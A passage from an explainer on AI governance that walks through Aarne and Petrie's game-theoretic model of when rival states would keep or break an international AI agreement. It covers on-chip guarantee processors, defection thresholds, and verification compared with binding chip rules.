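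Using two guarantee processors from rival blocs would reduce this danger but make accidental shutdowns more likely. Suppose each processor independently has a 1% chance of a flaw that lets forbidden work through. The work could run only if both processors were flawed, which has a 0.01% chance. But if each also has a 1% chance of wrongly blocking lawful work, there is about a 2% chance that at least one will block it.

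A flaw usually does less harm if it affects only a few sites, but a single compromised chip may be enough to leak a frontier model's weights. Limiting controls to high-risk facilities therefore greatly reduces the risk of a worldwide shutdown, but does much less to reduce the harm from stolen weights.

### Would rival states keep an agreement?

A comprehensive agreement would be of little use if its members expected to gain by breaking it. Aarne and Petrie study this with a simple model in which two rival states or blocs can each keep to the agreement or secretly break it to get ahead in AI. Once one side detects a violation by the other, it abandons the agreement too, and both race.

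The model sets the value of continued cooperation at 1, and the value of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. It has three other terms:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race, relative to cooperation.
- P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the state that breaks the agreement first wins the race, provided there is no catastrophe.

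A state that breaks the agreement gets U(W) only if the race avoids catastrophe and that state wins. Cooperation is the better choice if the expected value of breaking the agreement is less than 1:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie use 1.5 for U(W) and 0.1 for P(doom). U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is then 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so cooperation holds as long as P(W|D) is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.74. If breaking the agreement first gave a state a 60% chance of winning, the expected value of doing so would be 0.81, and the state would do better to cooperate. At 80%, the expected value would rise to 1.08, making it better to break the agreement.

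The value for P(doom) is based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. Aarne and Petrie chose a higher figure because the survey allowed for possible international cooperation and probably left out lesser catastrophes, such as a war over AI.

If a race is dangerous enough, no head start can justify it. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, cooperation holds at any chance of winning when U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is less than 1, or equivalently when

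P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

If U(W) is 1.5, this means a risk above one in three. Aarne and Petrie print the threshold as 1/U(W), which would be two in three. The two formulas give the same threshold only when U(W) is 2.

The table shows how high the first defector's chance of winning can be before cooperation fails.

| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) = 5% | P(doom) = 10% | P(doom) = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
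| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | Any chance |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 83% |
| 5 | 21% | 22% | 33% |

The result depends heavily on U(W), the value a state places on winning. Even if the other side detected a violation immediately, two evenly matched rivals would each have about a 50% chance of winning. In that case, with P(doom) at 10%, cooperation would hold only if U(W) were below about 2.2. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that U(W) could be from 2 to 10 for a state that values extra territory and resources as much as those it already has. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between such a state and one that mainly wants to keep its current position.

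They think an agreement based on verification may be more stable than one in which chips enforce binding rules. Under verification, a state whose rival breaks the agreement can respond at once with its own unrestricted chips, so breaking it first brings little advantage. Under binding rules, a state that gets around the controls may build a lead while its rival is still trying to unlock its own chips. It could even refuse to sign any change that would unlock them. Both effects raise P(W|D).

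If binding rules work, a state cannot break them, whereas an agreement based on verification could collapse overnight and leave both sides with huge numbers of unrestricted chips. Binding rules would also be better if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours, before anyone could respond. Aarne and Petrie thought this implausible in April 2025, so their preference for verification should carry less weight with anyone who now considers it likely.

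The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe such as nuclear war. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% limit would fall to about 68%, because a state would have less to fear from a race. Aarne and Petrie recognise this problem but think their general conclusion would still hold.

Suspicion can destabilise an agreement that both sides would prefer to keep. Suppose the first defector has a 65% chance of winning, with the other values unchanged. Breaking the agreement is then worth about 0.88, less than the 1 from cooperation. But a state that waits while its rival breaks the agreement gets only about 0.47, so it does better to break the agreement first if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above about 23%. Verification therefore has to catch violations and also reassure members who comply that others are complying too.

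A state that is already ahead may also refuse to join. Under Aarne and Petrie's example values, a state with an 80% chance of winning would prefer to race if P(doom) is 10%, but would prefer to join if it is 20%. The state that is behind could also offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

Aarne and Petrie apply the model to comprehensive agreements. Under targeted controls, a state could work at an unlisted site for longer before its rival noticed, which would raise P(W|D). In their example, an agreement that held when P(W|D) was 60% would fail if the extra time raised it to 80%.
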